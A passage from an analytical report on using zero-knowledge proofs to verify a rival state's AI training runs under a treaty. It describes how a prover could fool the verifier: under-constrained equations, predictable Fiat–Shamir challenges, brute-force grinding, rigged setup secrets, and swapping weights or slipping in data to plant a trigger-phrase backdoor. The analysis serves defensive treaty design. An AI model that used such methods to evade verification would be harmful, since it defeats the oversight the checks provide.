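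The computation has to take the form of layers of additions and multiplications. The slow chip starts with the claimed output and uses sumcheck to turn a claim about each layer into a claim about the layer before it. In the end it reaches the input, which it already has, and can check the last claim itself. The error is less than

ε = (log|y| + 5d log G)/|F|

where |y| is the length of the output, d the number of layers and G the number of operations in each layer. (The logarithms are to base 2, rounded up.) With 20 layers of 16,384 operations, an output of the same width and the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, this comes to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. Zebra needs no commitments to secret data, so this bound holds even if the fast chip has unlimited computing power.

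According to Wahby and colleagues, existing systems made the prover do at least 100,000 times as much work as the original computation, and usually more than 10 million times as much. They hoped that chips from a modern foundry would outperform chips from an old one by enough to make up for this. The prover and verifier chips together had to do better than a trusted but old-fashioned chip running the whole computation.

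Zebra did better than the trusted chip alone, but only in a narrow range of cases. Wahby and colleagues assumed a 350-nanometre process for the trusted chip and a 7-nanometre process for the untrusted one. For the number theoretic transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, Zebra roughly matched the trusted chip at 1,024 points and did two to three times better on larger inputs. It did about twice as well on several hundred parallel elliptic-curve operations. To do better, Zebra generally needed a technology gap of more than ten years between the two foundries and a computation with tens of thousands of operations.

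The slow chip used most of the energy. In the largest transform tabulated, with 8,192 points, it used about 17,000 microjoules and the fast chip used about 220. A single multiplication takes roughly a thousand times as much energy at 350 nanometres as at 45.

Wahby and colleagues' results come from circuit-design software, simulations and a cost model, not from manufactured chips. For the parts they compared with simulations, the model overestimated area by 8 to 11 percent and estimated delay to within 1 percent. This is good evidence of the design's rough cost, though a working pair of chips would be better evidence.

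Zebra is also awkward to operate. For each run, the slow chip needs fresh data that a trusted party has worked out in advance. At 10,000 runs a second, a 10-terabyte drive of this data lasts about a day before someone has to deliver another. The two chips may communicate only through the intended connection, and the fast chip must have no other way to send messages out. The cost comparison leaves out the work of preparing the data, on the assumption that thousands of checking chips share it. A later system, Giraffe, counts that work, and in *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing*, Wahby, Ji and colleagues found some cases in which the arrangement was still worthwhile.

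An agreement between P and V would differ from this in two ways. First, the owner of a Zebra system sees the input and the output, whereas V must not see P's data or weights. Zebra's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, so V would need the commitments and hiding techniques of the later systems. Second, Wahby and colleagues wanted to save the cost of running the computation on a trusted chip, but V can't run it at all, because P won't hand over the data. A proof that costs far more than the computation might therefore be worthwhile for two states even if it isn't for a chip buyer.

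V could check the proof on a slow machine that it trusts. Wahby and colleagues suggest using a chip from an older domestic foundry, or a processor made before anyone worried about trojans. The check that took Abbaszadeh and colleagues 130 milliseconds would take just over two minutes on a machine a thousand times slower than theirs.

### What each level of control gains

At level 1, a stolen attestation key doesn't help P prove a false statement because V's check doesn't use the key. P could also make the accelerator return wrong numbers, but P could send V wrong numbers without tampering with the accelerator.

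At level 2, P's foundry can add a trojan that no microscope would find. The trojan matters to V only if it affects the messages V receives. If it changes the training, P can't prove that the result follows from the agreed procedure. V can therefore check the declared run without destroying 300 accelerators to look for trojans.

At level 3, P can't get a false proof accepted by certifying its own chips, because V doesn't check whether the chips are genuine. But P can gain a small advantage by designing chips that search very quickly for a false proof that passes by chance.

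The advantage arises when P sends its proof as a file instead of answering V's questions live. P generates the "random" questions itself by hashing its earlier messages (the Fiat–Shamir transformation). If the questions are unfavorable, P can change its messages, hash again and get new questions without V noticing. With N attempts, its chance of cheating successfully is at most roughly N × ε.

Suppose P builds 10 million special chips that each make a trillion attempts per second. In a year they would make about 3 × 10²⁶ attempts. If ε is 2⁻¹²⁸, P's chance of success in that year is about one in a trillion. But if ε were 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷, as in the single matrix product above, P could expect to succeed in about half a day with just one of these chips. V therefore has to set ε based on P's total computing power, or ask its questions live so that P gets only one attempt each time.

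P's hardware does matter for keeping P's own secrets. The zero-knowledge property depends on random numbers that P generates, such as ρ in the Pedersen commitment. If a trojan made those numbers predictable to V, V might be able to test guesses about P's weights or data. A state in China's position could worry about this if it produced its proofs on Nvidia accelerators. It could generate the random numbers on a processor of its own, and V would have no reason to object, because soundness doesn't depend on those numbers.

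V does need to trust the machine it uses for checking. If P's foundry made V's random number generator, a trojan there could let P predict V's questions and prepare false answers that pass. The three levels of control would matter again for this machine, but V can choose the processor, keep it in its own building and repeat the check on a second machine from another maker.

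## What the verifier must get right

The verifier, V, can ignore the prover's chips only if its own check is correct. This requires a working program and equations in the proof that match what the two states agreed. The prover, P, must not be able to predict V's questions. The chance that V accepts a false proof must be small, even against an opponent with a state's computing power. Nobody may hold a secret that makes forgery possible, and V's own machine must report the result correctly. If any of these conditions fails, P can get a false claim accepted without tampering with any chips.

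### Equations that leave something out

A proof shows that P knows numbers that satisfy a list of equations. In a training step, one of these equations updates the weights:

W_new = W − ηG_W

Another equation, G_W = XᵀG_Z, makes G_W the true gradient. Suppose a programmer forgets to include it. P's software still calculates the gradient properly, so every honest proof passes and nothing looks wrong. But a dishonest P can now choose any weights W* it likes and set

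G_W = (W − W*)/η

The update then gives exactly W*. P could carry out the agreed run and, in the last step, switch to a model it had secretly trained on other data. The remaining equations would still hold, because G_W appears in none of them.

Programmers in this field call the list of equations a *circuit*, though it is not hardware. They call a circuit with this kind of gap *under-constrained*. Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, collected 141 flaws in systems that use SNARKs, a family of short proofs that are quick to check. The flaws came from security audits, public disclosures and bug trackers between 2018 and 2024, largely for blockchain projects.

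| Location of the flaw | Flaws | Flaws that let false statements pass |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | 99 | 94 |
| Compiler that turns code into equations | 6 | 2 |
| Software that makes and checks proofs | 23 | 17 |
| Surrounding application | 13 | 11 |
| Total | 141 | 124 |

Of the 99 flaws in the equations, 95 left something under-constrained. In 32 of these, the programmer mistranslated ordinary logic into equations, and in 25 the inputs lacked constraints. In 14, the software calculated a value but no equation constrained it, as with the gradient above. Another eight came from arithmetic that wraps around at the prime, which is how −5 could be treated as 92 in the ReLU example.

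These counts cover only flaws that people found and published, so they don't show how many remain in any one system. Many had no demonstrated exploit, and Chaliasos and colleagues knew of no malicious attack on a SNARK system. The first two known exploits came in early 2026, according to zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected*, and both were due to a mistake in the setup, not in the equations. Still, the survey suggests that V should check the equations first, because they account for 70 percent of the flaws and a proof of training would need a large new set of them.

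Ordinary testing is bad at finding under-constrained circuits, because tests mostly use honest values, which pass. Chaliasos and colleagues suggest testing with values that are slightly wrong. V could take an honest training step, change one gradient and check whether the equations still hold. Specialised tools for finding these circuits also exist, but auditors had used any specialised tool in only 5 of the 75 relevant audits.

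### The forged proof that Google's software accepted

In 2026, Google published a proof about a secret quantum program that performed a key step in breaking a common type of encryption. Google wanted to show how few resources the program needed without revealing the program itself. One version used at most 2.1 million Toffoli gates, an operation that is resource-intensive on quantum hardware. About two weeks later, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) presented a proof for a program that supposedly used none. Google's unpatched verification code accepted the proof, even though the program actually used almost 6 million.

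Google had used a *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, in which a fixed set of equations describes a simple processor. The proof shows that this processor ran a given piece of ordinary software, so nobody has to write new equations for each task. Google's software simulated the secret quantum program on 9,024 random inputs, checked the results and counted the operations. Trail of Bits, a security company, found inputs to this software that made it miscount the operations, and others that used operations a quantum computer can't perform.

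The proof system worked as designed, because the software did run on some secret input and report zero gates. Google fixed the software, and Trail of Bits says the errors do not affect Google's scientific claims.

V might want a virtual machine for training too, since it could then read an ordinary program instead of millions of equations. But P would look for mistakes in that program. Google's programmers had switched off some memory-safety checks, presumably because each check adds computation to the proof. Training runs are long, so programmers would be very tempted to take the same shortcuts. V also couldn't tell a forged proof from a real one by examining it, because the zero-knowledge property that hides P's data would hide the forgery just as well.

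Careful companies make other mistakes of this sort. Trail of Bits audited Longfellow, a Google library for proofs about digital identity documents, and found a high-severity flaw that lets someone bypass a check on a document's attributes.

### Questions that P can predict

In the matrix example, V's random numbers were r = (10, 20). If P had known them in advance, it could have changed the second row of C from (43, 50) to (45, 49). V would then have calculated 45 × 10 + 49 × 20 = 1,430, which is 72 modulo 97, the number it expected.

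When P sends its proof as a file, it uses the Fiat–Shamir transformation to compute

r = Hash(statement ‖ commitments ‖ C)

and V repeats the calculation when it checks the file. P can't adjust C to suit r, because any change to C gives a different r. This is safe only if everything that P could adjust goes into the hash, and if the hash behaves like a random choice.

Programmers sometimes leave something out of the formula. If C were missing, P could work out r first and then choose the row (45, 49). Chaliasos and colleagues describe a flaw of this kind called "Frozen Heart", which spread to standard implementations of a popular proof system, Plonk, because the papers had described the hashing step incompletely. In June 2025, zkSecurity found another mistake in how the Solana blockchain's software for confidential transfers handled such questions, which could have let an attacker manipulate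 transfers without anyone noticing.

Another attack works even if the programmers make no mistake. In 2025, the cryptographers Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed how to prove false statements in a well-known protocol that applies sumcheck layer by layer, much as the Zebra chips do. The attacker writes the program that the proof is about and has it compute the Fiat–Shamir hash. The program can therefore work out in advance the single point V will test, and produce an output that differs from the one P claims but agrees with it at that point. P can then follow the rest of the protocol honestly, and V accepts.

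The attack works with any hash function the two states choose, but the program has to be written for that function. The three cryptographers also showed that an attacker can take any program and construct another that computes the same thing but allows a forged proof. So even if P's version of the training program gives the right results on every test, V still has to read its code or write the program itself.

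*New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, describes the result as exciting in theory but unlikely to break real systems, because the programs involved are still highly contrived. That is probably right for software that nobody has a reason to rig, but in a treaty, P would help draft the training program and would have a reason to rig it.

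V can't simply ban hash functions from the program either, because P may link its training steps by recursion. Each proof then has to check the one before it, and that check normally includes the Fiat–Shamir hash. Allowing the hash means V has to examine the program more closely, though nobody has shown that it makes an honestly written recursive proof unsafe.

V can avoid the problem by choosing its questions live. P first commits to its program, data and intermediate results. V draws r only afterwards, so nothing P has already fixed can depend on it. A program that computes a hash gives P no advantage, because V's question doesn't come from a hash.

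Live questions have drawbacks. They are hard to combine with recursion, since V would have to question P about every training step. A recording of the exchange also wouldn't convince a third state, because P and V could have agreed on the questions beforehand. Finally, some zero-knowledge guarantees assume that V chooses its questions at random, so they may not protect P's secrets if V chooses questions designed to extract them.

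The states could solve the last two problems by drawing the numbers jointly. Each commits to a random number, then all reveal their numbers and add them modulo the prime. The result is random if at least one state chose honestly, provided that nobody can refuse to reveal after seeing the others' numbers. They could also do this once, after P has made its commitments, and require P to include the result in every later hash. P could still send a file, but its program couldn't have predicted the questions.

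### How many attempts a state can make

Fiat–Shamir also lets P keep trying until a false proof passes by luck. The chance that this happens within N attempts is at most roughly N × ε. Cryptographers express ε in bits, so 100-bit security means ε = 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

Suppose P makes 2⁸⁰ attempts, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. At 100 bits its chance of success is

2⁸⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ = 2⁻²⁰

or about one in a million. At 128 bits it is 2⁻⁴⁸, or about one in 280 trillion.

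For a company, 2⁸⁰ attempts would be a huge undertaking. The 10 million special chips imagined earlier would make that many in about 34 hours. If P ran them for a year, its chance of success at 100 bits would rise to one in 4,000.

Odds of one in 4,000 won't deter P from trying to cheat. P searches in its own building and sends a proof only if it passes, so it risks nothing by failing. V therefore has to choose a margin that makes success practically impossible.

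If P's special chip makes attempts 1,000 times as fast as an ordinary accelerator, P gains about ten bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. V can cancel that advantage by adding ten bits to the margin, for example by using a larger prime, and this slows the check only slightly. A billionfold speed-up would gain P about 30 bits.

V should also check what the advertised number of bits of security is based on. For some hash-based systems, it depends on a mathematical conjecture, and cryptographers can prove only a lower number.

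### Starting parameters with a secret inside

Some of the shortest proofs need public parameters that someone has to make from a secret number. In a typical scheme, these are

G, τG, τ²G, …

where G is an element of a suitable group and τ is the secret. Nobody knows a practical way to work out τ from the published values. To commit to a polynomial f, P combines the values into f(τ)G.

With τ = 30 and arithmetic modulo 97, the polynomials 1 + 2x and 31 + x both equal 61 at x = τ, so they have the same commitment, 61G. P can't feasibly find such a pair unless it knows τ. If it does, it can commit to one polynomial and later open the commitment as the other, so the commitment doesn't bind P to either one. Fuchsbauer notes in *Subversion-zero-knowledge SNARKs* that soundness breaks down completely if anyone knows τ.

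States have manipulated public parameters before. *NIZKs with an Untrusted CRS* (Bellare, Fuchsbauer and Scafuro, 2016) cites the random number generator Dual EC as its precedent. The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed Dual EC around two published points on a curve, and anyone who knew a certain relation between the points could predict the generator's output. The NSA said it had generated the points in a "secure, classified way". Dual EC became an American and then an international standard, and in 2014 researchers showed that someone who knew the relation could break encrypted internet connections.

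Several parties can make the parameters together in a *ceremony* so that no one learns τ. P might choose 6 and publish 6G. V then chooses 5 and multiplies to get 30G, so τ is 30. The higher powers work the same way. Both then destroy their numbers, and someone would need both to recover τ. With more participants, the parameters are safe as long as one participant is honest and destroys its number. Each participant must also prove that it followed the procedure. The cryptocurrency Zcash set up its parameters this way.

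Bellare and colleagues doubted how well such ceremonies work in practice. They asked who would take part and why anyone should trust them, given the evidence that companies had cooperated with the NSA, willingly or under court orders. Two rival states can answer this more easily than a cryptocurrency's users can, because V takes part itself and has to trust only its own people and machine. A third state that wanted to rely on the proofs would need its own turn in the ceremony.

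A ceremony can also fail because somebody forgets part of it. In the two exploits of early 2026, the projects had skipped the last stage of the setup, leaving two parameters that should have been independent set to the same placeholder. This made two terms in the verifier's equation easy to cancel, so anyone could forge a proof from public information. One attacker emptied a small pool of about $5,000. In the other case, well-meaning hackers removed about $1.4 million before a thief could. V could catch this mistake by comparing the two parameters, but zkSecurity, which audits such systems, admits that auditors often don't see the setup a project finally uses.

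Bellare and colleagues proved that no system of this kind can be both zero-knowledge when the parameters are made honestly and sound when an adversary makes them, unless V could check the statement without a proof. To show that a proof reveals nothing, cryptographers show that whoever makes the parameters could produce a convincing proof without knowing the secret data. The same method must also work for false statements, so if P makes the parameters, P can forge proofs of them. If the method worked only for true statements, V could use it to tell true statements from false ones and wouldn't need P.

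Bellare and colleagues showed that the reverse is possible by constructing a system that is sound under honest parameters and remains zero-knowledge under dishonest ones. V could then make the parameters alone, since it has no reason to fool itself, and P's secrets would still be safe. Fuchsbauer showed, under an extra cryptographic assumption, that several of the most efficient SNARKs already have this property or need only a small addition to get it.

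P does have to check the parameters before using them. In one scheme for selling information over the Bitcoin network, the buyer made the parameters and the seller proved it had the solution to a Sudoku puzzle. Other researchers found that a buyer who rigged the parameters could learn something about the solution before paying. P's model and data would be a more attractive target than a Sudoku solution.

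If V generates the parameters alone, P's intelligence service would have to steal only one secret for P to forge proofs that V cannot distinguish from honest ones. V should destroy the secret, and probably the machine that generated it, as soon as the parameters are ready.

Two states would do better to choose a proof system without such a secret. Systems built from hash functions use only a standard public function, so P has nothing to rig in private. Their security argument relies on treating the function as perfectly random, which Fuchsbauer describes as a heuristic, but V already accepts that assumption if it uses Fiat–Shamir. The proofs are larger and take somewhat longer to check, which matters on a blockchain, where thousands of computers repeat every check, but hardly matters between two governments.

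V also has to look at the whole chain of proofs. Some projects make a large hash-based proof and then compress it with a second system that needs a secret setup. Chaliasos and colleagues point out that the compressed proof is only as trustworthy as the weaker of the two systems, so V should ask for the large proof.

### V's own software and machines

V's checking program can contain mistakes even if the proof system is sound on paper. In the survey, 16 of the 23 flaws in software that makes and checks proofs were in the verifier. OtterSec's *Unverified evaluations in Dusk's PLONK* describes a later example from the blockchain project Dusk. The verifier failed to check four numbers in the proof against trusted commitments before using them. A dishonest prover could choose these numbers to make the final equation hold, and so create any amount of the project's currency.

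Errors can also occur just outside the proof. A proof that works modulo 97 treats 5 and 102 as the same number. If V's program doesn't reject numbers above 96, P can submit one proof twice, as run number 5 and run number 102, and appear to have accounted for two training runs. Of the 13 flaws that Chaliasos and colleagues found in the applications surrounding proof systems, nine involved passing unchecked data to the proof system.

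Two teams could write separate checking programs from the same specification, and V would accept a proof only if both programs did. This would protect against a mistake in one program, like the one in Dusk's verifier. It wouldn't help with a missing gradient equation, because both programs would check the same incomplete list. To catch that, V would need a second, independently written set of equations and a second proof, which might roughly double P's proving work. Some blockchain projects are experimenting with several proof systems at once, and they accept that a disagreement may halt everything. Two states could tolerate a delay while experts worked out which program was wrong.

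*Formal verification*, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that software matches its specification, would go further. The tool Picus can do part of this for a set of equations by verifying that they have at most one answer. Other researchers have partly verified one step of a compiler. Chaliasos and colleagues asked whether verifiers might be verified next, since they are relatively small programs.

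In March 2025, zkSecurity introduced Clean, a language in which programmers write equations together with machine-checked proofs that the equations are correct. One of its first examples was the addition of 8-bit numbers. A training step is much more complex, but training repeats a fairly short list of operations an enormous number of times, so a library of verified parts seems feasible. V can't use formal verification to check whether the specification itself is right. If the two states forgot to require random initial weights, a verified program would accept a training run that started from non-random ones.

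V's hardware could be rigged too, if P reached V's suppliers. A trojan in V's computer would need a signal to trigger it to change "reject" to "accept", and P could hide that signal in the proof file, which P writes. V can make this difficult by running the check on three computers with processors from different makers. If each had a 1 percent chance of containing P's trojan, and these chances were independent, the chance that all three had one would be one in a million. Chipmakers share suppliers, so the real figure would be higher. V can also combine random numbers from all three computers, and the result is unpredictable if at least one of the generators is good.

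This is a far smaller job than vetting P's fleet, which would require V to destroy about 300 accelerators and guard thousands more for months in a building P owns. Baker and colleagues warn that insecure AI chips may have to be replaced altogether.

To check a proof, V needs three ordinary computers in its own building. The most compact proofs are smaller than a kilobyte, according to Fuchsbauer, and take milliseconds to check. If V suspects a computer, it can replace it the same afternoon without asking P. The equations are harder to get right than the hardware, but they are public, so V's experts, P's experts and outsiders can all study them for as long as they like. P would never allow that for the design of its accelerator.

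But P's experts would be studying them for flaws to exploit, and P would keep quiet about any they found. Blockchain companies pay rewards of up to $500,000 for a serious flaw, but a way to fake any training run would be worth much more to P. Using it would also leave less evidence than stealing keys from 1,250 servers, because only a handful of mathematicians would know and there would be no altered hardware for an inspector to find.

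If someone finds a flaw in the equations, V can correct them and ask P to prove the same run again, because P's commitments still fix the data, the initial weights and the final model. V has no such remedy for a forged attestation. An honest P can produce the new proof if it has kept its files, but a P that relied on the flaw has no run that fits both the old commitments and the new equations. A P that cheats this way therefore risks exposure if anyone finds the flaw while the agreement lasts. For this to work, the agreement must oblige P to store the committed data and pay for a second proof, perhaps years after the original run.

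## What it costs to prove a training run

Proving the training of a large model still takes too much computation for P to produce one proof, let alone a second. The proofs with the fastest published times leave out most of the training.

### What researchers have proved so far

Kaizen, the 2024 system from Abbaszadeh and colleagues, proves ordinary training in full. It takes 882 seconds to prove each training step for VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights, so proving a run of 10,000 steps would take 102 days. VGG-11 is still the largest model with a proof of ordinary training in the comparison that Liang and colleagues published in October 2026. The largest version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, about 40,000 times as many as VGG-11.

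Researchers have reached much larger models by proving *fine-tuning*, in which a developer adjusts an existing model. A common method, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns holds 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096, which together hold only 65,536 numbers. P still has to carry the error backwards through the original weights but doesn't have to prove any change to them.

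A system called VeriLoRA proves the forward pass, backward pass and weight update for one fine-tuning step on a small batch. For OPT-13B, a language model with 13 billion weights, this takes about 250 seconds on Nvidia A100 GPUs, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang).

Akgül and colleagues report shorter times for LoRA, though their performance figures need caution. They used a server with two to four GPUs and texts of 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A step took 16.8 seconds when the thin matrices were 8 numbers wide and 31.2 seconds when they were 16 wide. Doubling the length of the texts raised the first figure to 40 seconds. Their description of the experiments doesn't give the size of the original model, so the times may be shorter because the model was smaller than OPT-13B.

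Both fine-tuning proofs start from a finished model, so neither would show whether P had trained that model on forbidden data or used too much compute.

zkLLMPoT, the system from Liang and colleagues, needs 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, but it covers only a single forward pass, so it proves how a finished model scores and not how P trained it. A model that P had trained with ten times the permitted computing could get the same score and would pass just as easily.

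Liang and colleagues got the 131 seconds by adding up times for separate operations, not by timing a complete proof. They measured the main operations on one A100, using made-up inputs of 512 tokens, and estimated some of the non-linear operations from measurements at other sizes. They had the GPU to themselves. When other people's jobs shared it, the same work ran up to 70 times slower.

The total also leaves out the time P needs to commit to the model's weights. This takes a little over two minutes per billion weights, or about half an hour for this model. P does it only once for a finished model, because the weights don't change. During training they change at every step, so P would have to commit to them again each time and also prove the backward pass.

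### The cost of proving every step

According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Baker and colleagues give an estimated overhead of about 500,000 times for proofs of training. For a run that costs $100 million, this comes to

$100 million × 500,000 = $50 trillion,

which is not far from half of the world's yearly economic output. If the run took 90 days and P made the proof on the same machines, it would finish in about 123,000 years. The factor is in line with the minimum of 100,000 that Wahby and colleagues reported in 2016.

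The zkLLMPoT measurements allow a rough check. A forward pass takes about two operations per weight for each token, so 13 billion weights and 512 tokens require some 13 trillion operations. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations a second. At 40 percent of that rate, the pass takes about a tenth of a second, and the proof takes roughly 1,200 times as long. At that ratio, proving the $100 million run would cost $120 billion, and P would also have to pay for proving the backward pass and committing to new weights at every step.

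No single overhead factor applies to every model. In the tests by Liang and colleagues, a model with 104 times as many weights took only 8.3 times as long to prove, because the work in a sumcheck grows more slowly than the work of multiplying the matrices. The overhead should therefore shrink as models grow. But even if it halved every year, a complete proof would take ten years to fall to the same amount of work as the run itself from a starting overhead of 1,200, and 19 years from 500,000.

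### Why rounding makes proofs harder

These proofs use exact whole numbers, but accelerators round, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4 from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then adds the other 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

Rounding makes the quick check of a matrix product unreliable. Even an honest accelerator's C contains small errors, so A(Br) and Cr differ and V rejects a correct result. The states could get around this in three ways, each with a drawback.

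P could train in whole numbers from the start. Whole-number sums come out the same in any order, so the quick check would work again. Nvidia's H100 can multiply 8-bit whole numbers, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that no frontier model used them for all of its pre-training. Training this way would probably make the model somewhat worse. Akgül and colleagues tested fine-tuning with fixed-point arithmetic, in which whole numbers stand for fractions. The models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, rose by 2 to 3 percent.

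V could instead accept small differences, as Akgül and colleagues do by allowing each update a stated tolerance. Rounding errors mostly cancel out, but a dishonest P could choose errors that push the model the same way at every step. Cryptographers have begun to design sumchecks that tolerate approximation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a workable version could reduce the computation in the most demanding part of their proofs by a factor of 10 to 100, but someone would first have to find an error limit that separates rounding from cheating.

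The third way is to put the rounding itself into the equations. The proof then treats each number as a sign, an exponent and a string of digits, and shows that every multiplication and addition followed the chip's rounding rule. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this takes about 90 equations for each multiplication and the addition that follows it. One of the matrix products in Llama 3.1 405B, on 2,048 tokens, has 550 billion multiplications. At the speed they assume, 1,024 GPUs would need nearly 14 hours to prove it. Proving every matrix multiplication in a training step on those tokens would take them about seven years. (The paper's own total for such a step is some 25 times higher, which doesn't fit its figure for the single product.)

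These equations have to match the accelerator exactly. The H100, AMD's MI300X and Intel's Gaudi 3 differ in the pattern in which they add up partial results, how they round and how they treat extremely small numbers, so engineers currently have to write the equations for each chip by hand. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues don't discuss a Chinese chip. For a run on Huawei's Ascend accelerators, Huawei would have to document the rounding and the order of the sums, or V would have to work them out by testing chips, and nobody knows yet how many tests V would need to be sure of them.

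V doesn't have to trust this documentation the way it has to trust a signing key, because if Huawei described the rounding wrongly, P's honest proofs would fail. V does have to read the rounding rule before accepting it, since a strange rule could let P steer the result. An ordinary rule that determines every result would prevent this, whoever made the chip. P could also avoid the issue by doing the declared run on its Nvidia machines.

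### Proving a random sample of the run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to keep the exact rounding and prove only a small random part of the training. Their protocol has five stages:

1. Before training, P publishes one hash that fixes its dataset, its initial weights and a private description of the procedure. V commits to a secret random seed.
2. V picks random examples from the dataset. P runs one training step on them and proves that it followed the description.
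3. During the run, P hashes six tables of intermediate results in every layer at every step and publishes the hashes in a chain. A network tap separately hashes the traffic between the servers.
4. When the run ends, V signs the last link of the chain and reveals its seed. The seed determines which steps, layers and table entries P has to prove.
5. P loads the stored weights for each chosen step and runs it again. It then proves that the chosen numbers match the published hashes, follow from the procedure and agree with the recorded traffic.

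P computes the hashes using *Merkle trees*. It hashes each entry of a table, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left. To show later that a particular number was in a table of a billion entries, P needs to reveal only about 30 of the intermediate hashes.

V checks 4,605 random entries in each matrix product it examines. If P has falsified at least 1 percent of the entries, the chance that V checks none of the false ones is about 10⁻²⁰. The proofs run in a zero-knowledge virtual machine with eight special circuits for operations such as rounded multiplication. V would have to study those circuits closely, since an error in one could let P forge proofs, much as Trail of Bits did with Google's software.

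P produces all the other evidence, so without the tap it could publish a consistent set of hashes for work that the declared machines never did. The tap also records each round of communication between the servers, so V can count the training steps and compare the total with P's declaration.

The protocol doesn't fully cover what P does before and after the declared run. The first hash fixes the initial weights, but the protocol doesn't prove that P generated them at random. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave that proof for a later version. They also cover only *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Developers often then improve the model with reinforcement learning, where it trains on its own answers, and covering that would require extending the protocol.

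Within pre-training, the protocol covers only *dense* models, which use all their weights for every token. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, both Chinese, are *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through a small part of the network. For such models, P would also have to prove which part handled each token. So for a prover in China's position, the current protocol doesn't cover some of the most relevant models.

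### Which figures are measurements

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the added cost at 2 to 10 percent for a $100 million run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Only part of this rests on measurements:

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the calculations repeatable | 1.6–8.2% of training cost | Measurement with a 7-billion-weight Llama on eight H100s |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for improved software; a test version added 1.6–3.3% |
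| Total added cost | about 2–10% | Estimate for a model 58 times as large as the one in the test |
| Equations per multiplication and addition | about 90 | Estimate, with a range of 50–150 |
| Proving speed | 1 million equations a second per GPU | Assumption |
| Proof of one sampled step | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, about $14,000 | Calculation from the two figures above |
| All proofs for the run | about $326,000 | Calculation for one possible mix of checks |
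| Time to a deployable proof of concept | about 36 months | Estimate |

Most of the added computing time comes from making the calculations repeatable. A GPU normally splits a long sum among many small processors and adds their results in whatever order they finish. Because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different answer, so the hash from a second run may not match the published one. Forcing a fixed order slowed the test model by 1.6 percent with texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9 percent with 4,096 and 8.2 percent with 8,192. Most of the delay came from attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others, so longer texts would probably slow it further.

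The test didn't include *tensor parallelism*, which splits single matrix products among the GPUs in a server and is common in large runs. The GPUs have to add up their partial results after each product. The fast method isn't repeatable for messages above 128 megabytes, and the repeatable settings cut the speed of the exchange by 64 to 89 percent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think the GPUs could do other work during most of the delay, but they calculate that the delay might add 6 to 10 percent to the time each step takes. They propose custom software that would avoid the problem. Until someone writes it and tests it on a large cluster, 10 percent isn't a safe upper limit.

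Storage could also exceed the budget set by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, which covers a rolling store of the weights from the last 100 steps. For a model with 405 billion weights, each copy takes 810 gigabytes, so 100 copies take 81 terabytes. But if V reveals its seed only at the end, it may pick any step, and keeping the weights for all 100,000 would take 81 petabytes. P could save fewer copies and recalculate the steps in between. V could also ask its questions about each block of 100 steps when that block ends, but the team hasn't worked out the error bounds for that version.

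The 36-month forecast is partly a hope, because Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and consider three of them critical. Two of these three are making attention repeatable with little overhead and matching the raw network traffic to the tables that P has hashed. The third and riskiest is proving a language model's backward pass with the accelerator's own rounding. When they wrote, nobody had done this even for a million weights, and they concede that a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. Their schedule is still shorter than the six to ten years they expect special verification chips to take.

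### What a small sample misses

Sampling works best against large violations of the limit on computing. If P trains a wider model than it declared, the tables have the wrong shape and the first check fails. If it trains on twice as much data as it committed to, half of the examples aren't in the committed dataset, and seven random checks have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that such checks cost only $15,000 to $25,000 for the whole run.

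But P may need to falsify only one step. Suppose it secretly trains a second model and, at step 60,000 of 100,000, replaces the declared weights with the secret ones. P then trains honestly from the new weights, so all the later steps pass. If V samples 1,000 steps, it has a 1 percent chance of picking the false one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their protocol as good for detecting bulk cheating. A complete proof would catch the replacement with near certainty.

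V might be able to close this gap with little extra computation. Adam, a standard method of updating weights, moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate in one step, whereas replacing the model would move most weights much further. V could have P open a few thousand random weights before and after every step and prove that none had moved that far. Based on the paper's equation counts, doing this for all 100,000 steps would take about a tenth of the work of proving one sampled step. P could still change the model gradually, but it would then have to falsify many steps, which sampling is good at detecting.

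Small changes to the data are harder to catch. A run of this size processes nearly 16 trillion tokens, or about 7.6 billion texts of 2,048 tokens each. Suppose P slips in 1,000 texts that aren't in its committed dataset. If V checks a million random texts, it has only a 12 percent chance of finding one of them. This makes no difference if the rule only limits computing, but a thousand texts might be enough to teach a model a secret response to a trigger phrase.

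Larger samples quickly become expensive. The budget of $326,000 pays for 10 complete sampled steps and about 10,600 smaller checks, most of which cover a single operation. Proving 1,000 complete steps would cost about $14 million and raise the total overhead from 2–10 percent to 16–24 percent. Each proof also assumes a batch of only 2,048 tokens. If the run has 100,000 steps, each step processes about 156 million tokens, so V would be checking a small fraction of the tokens in each sampled step.

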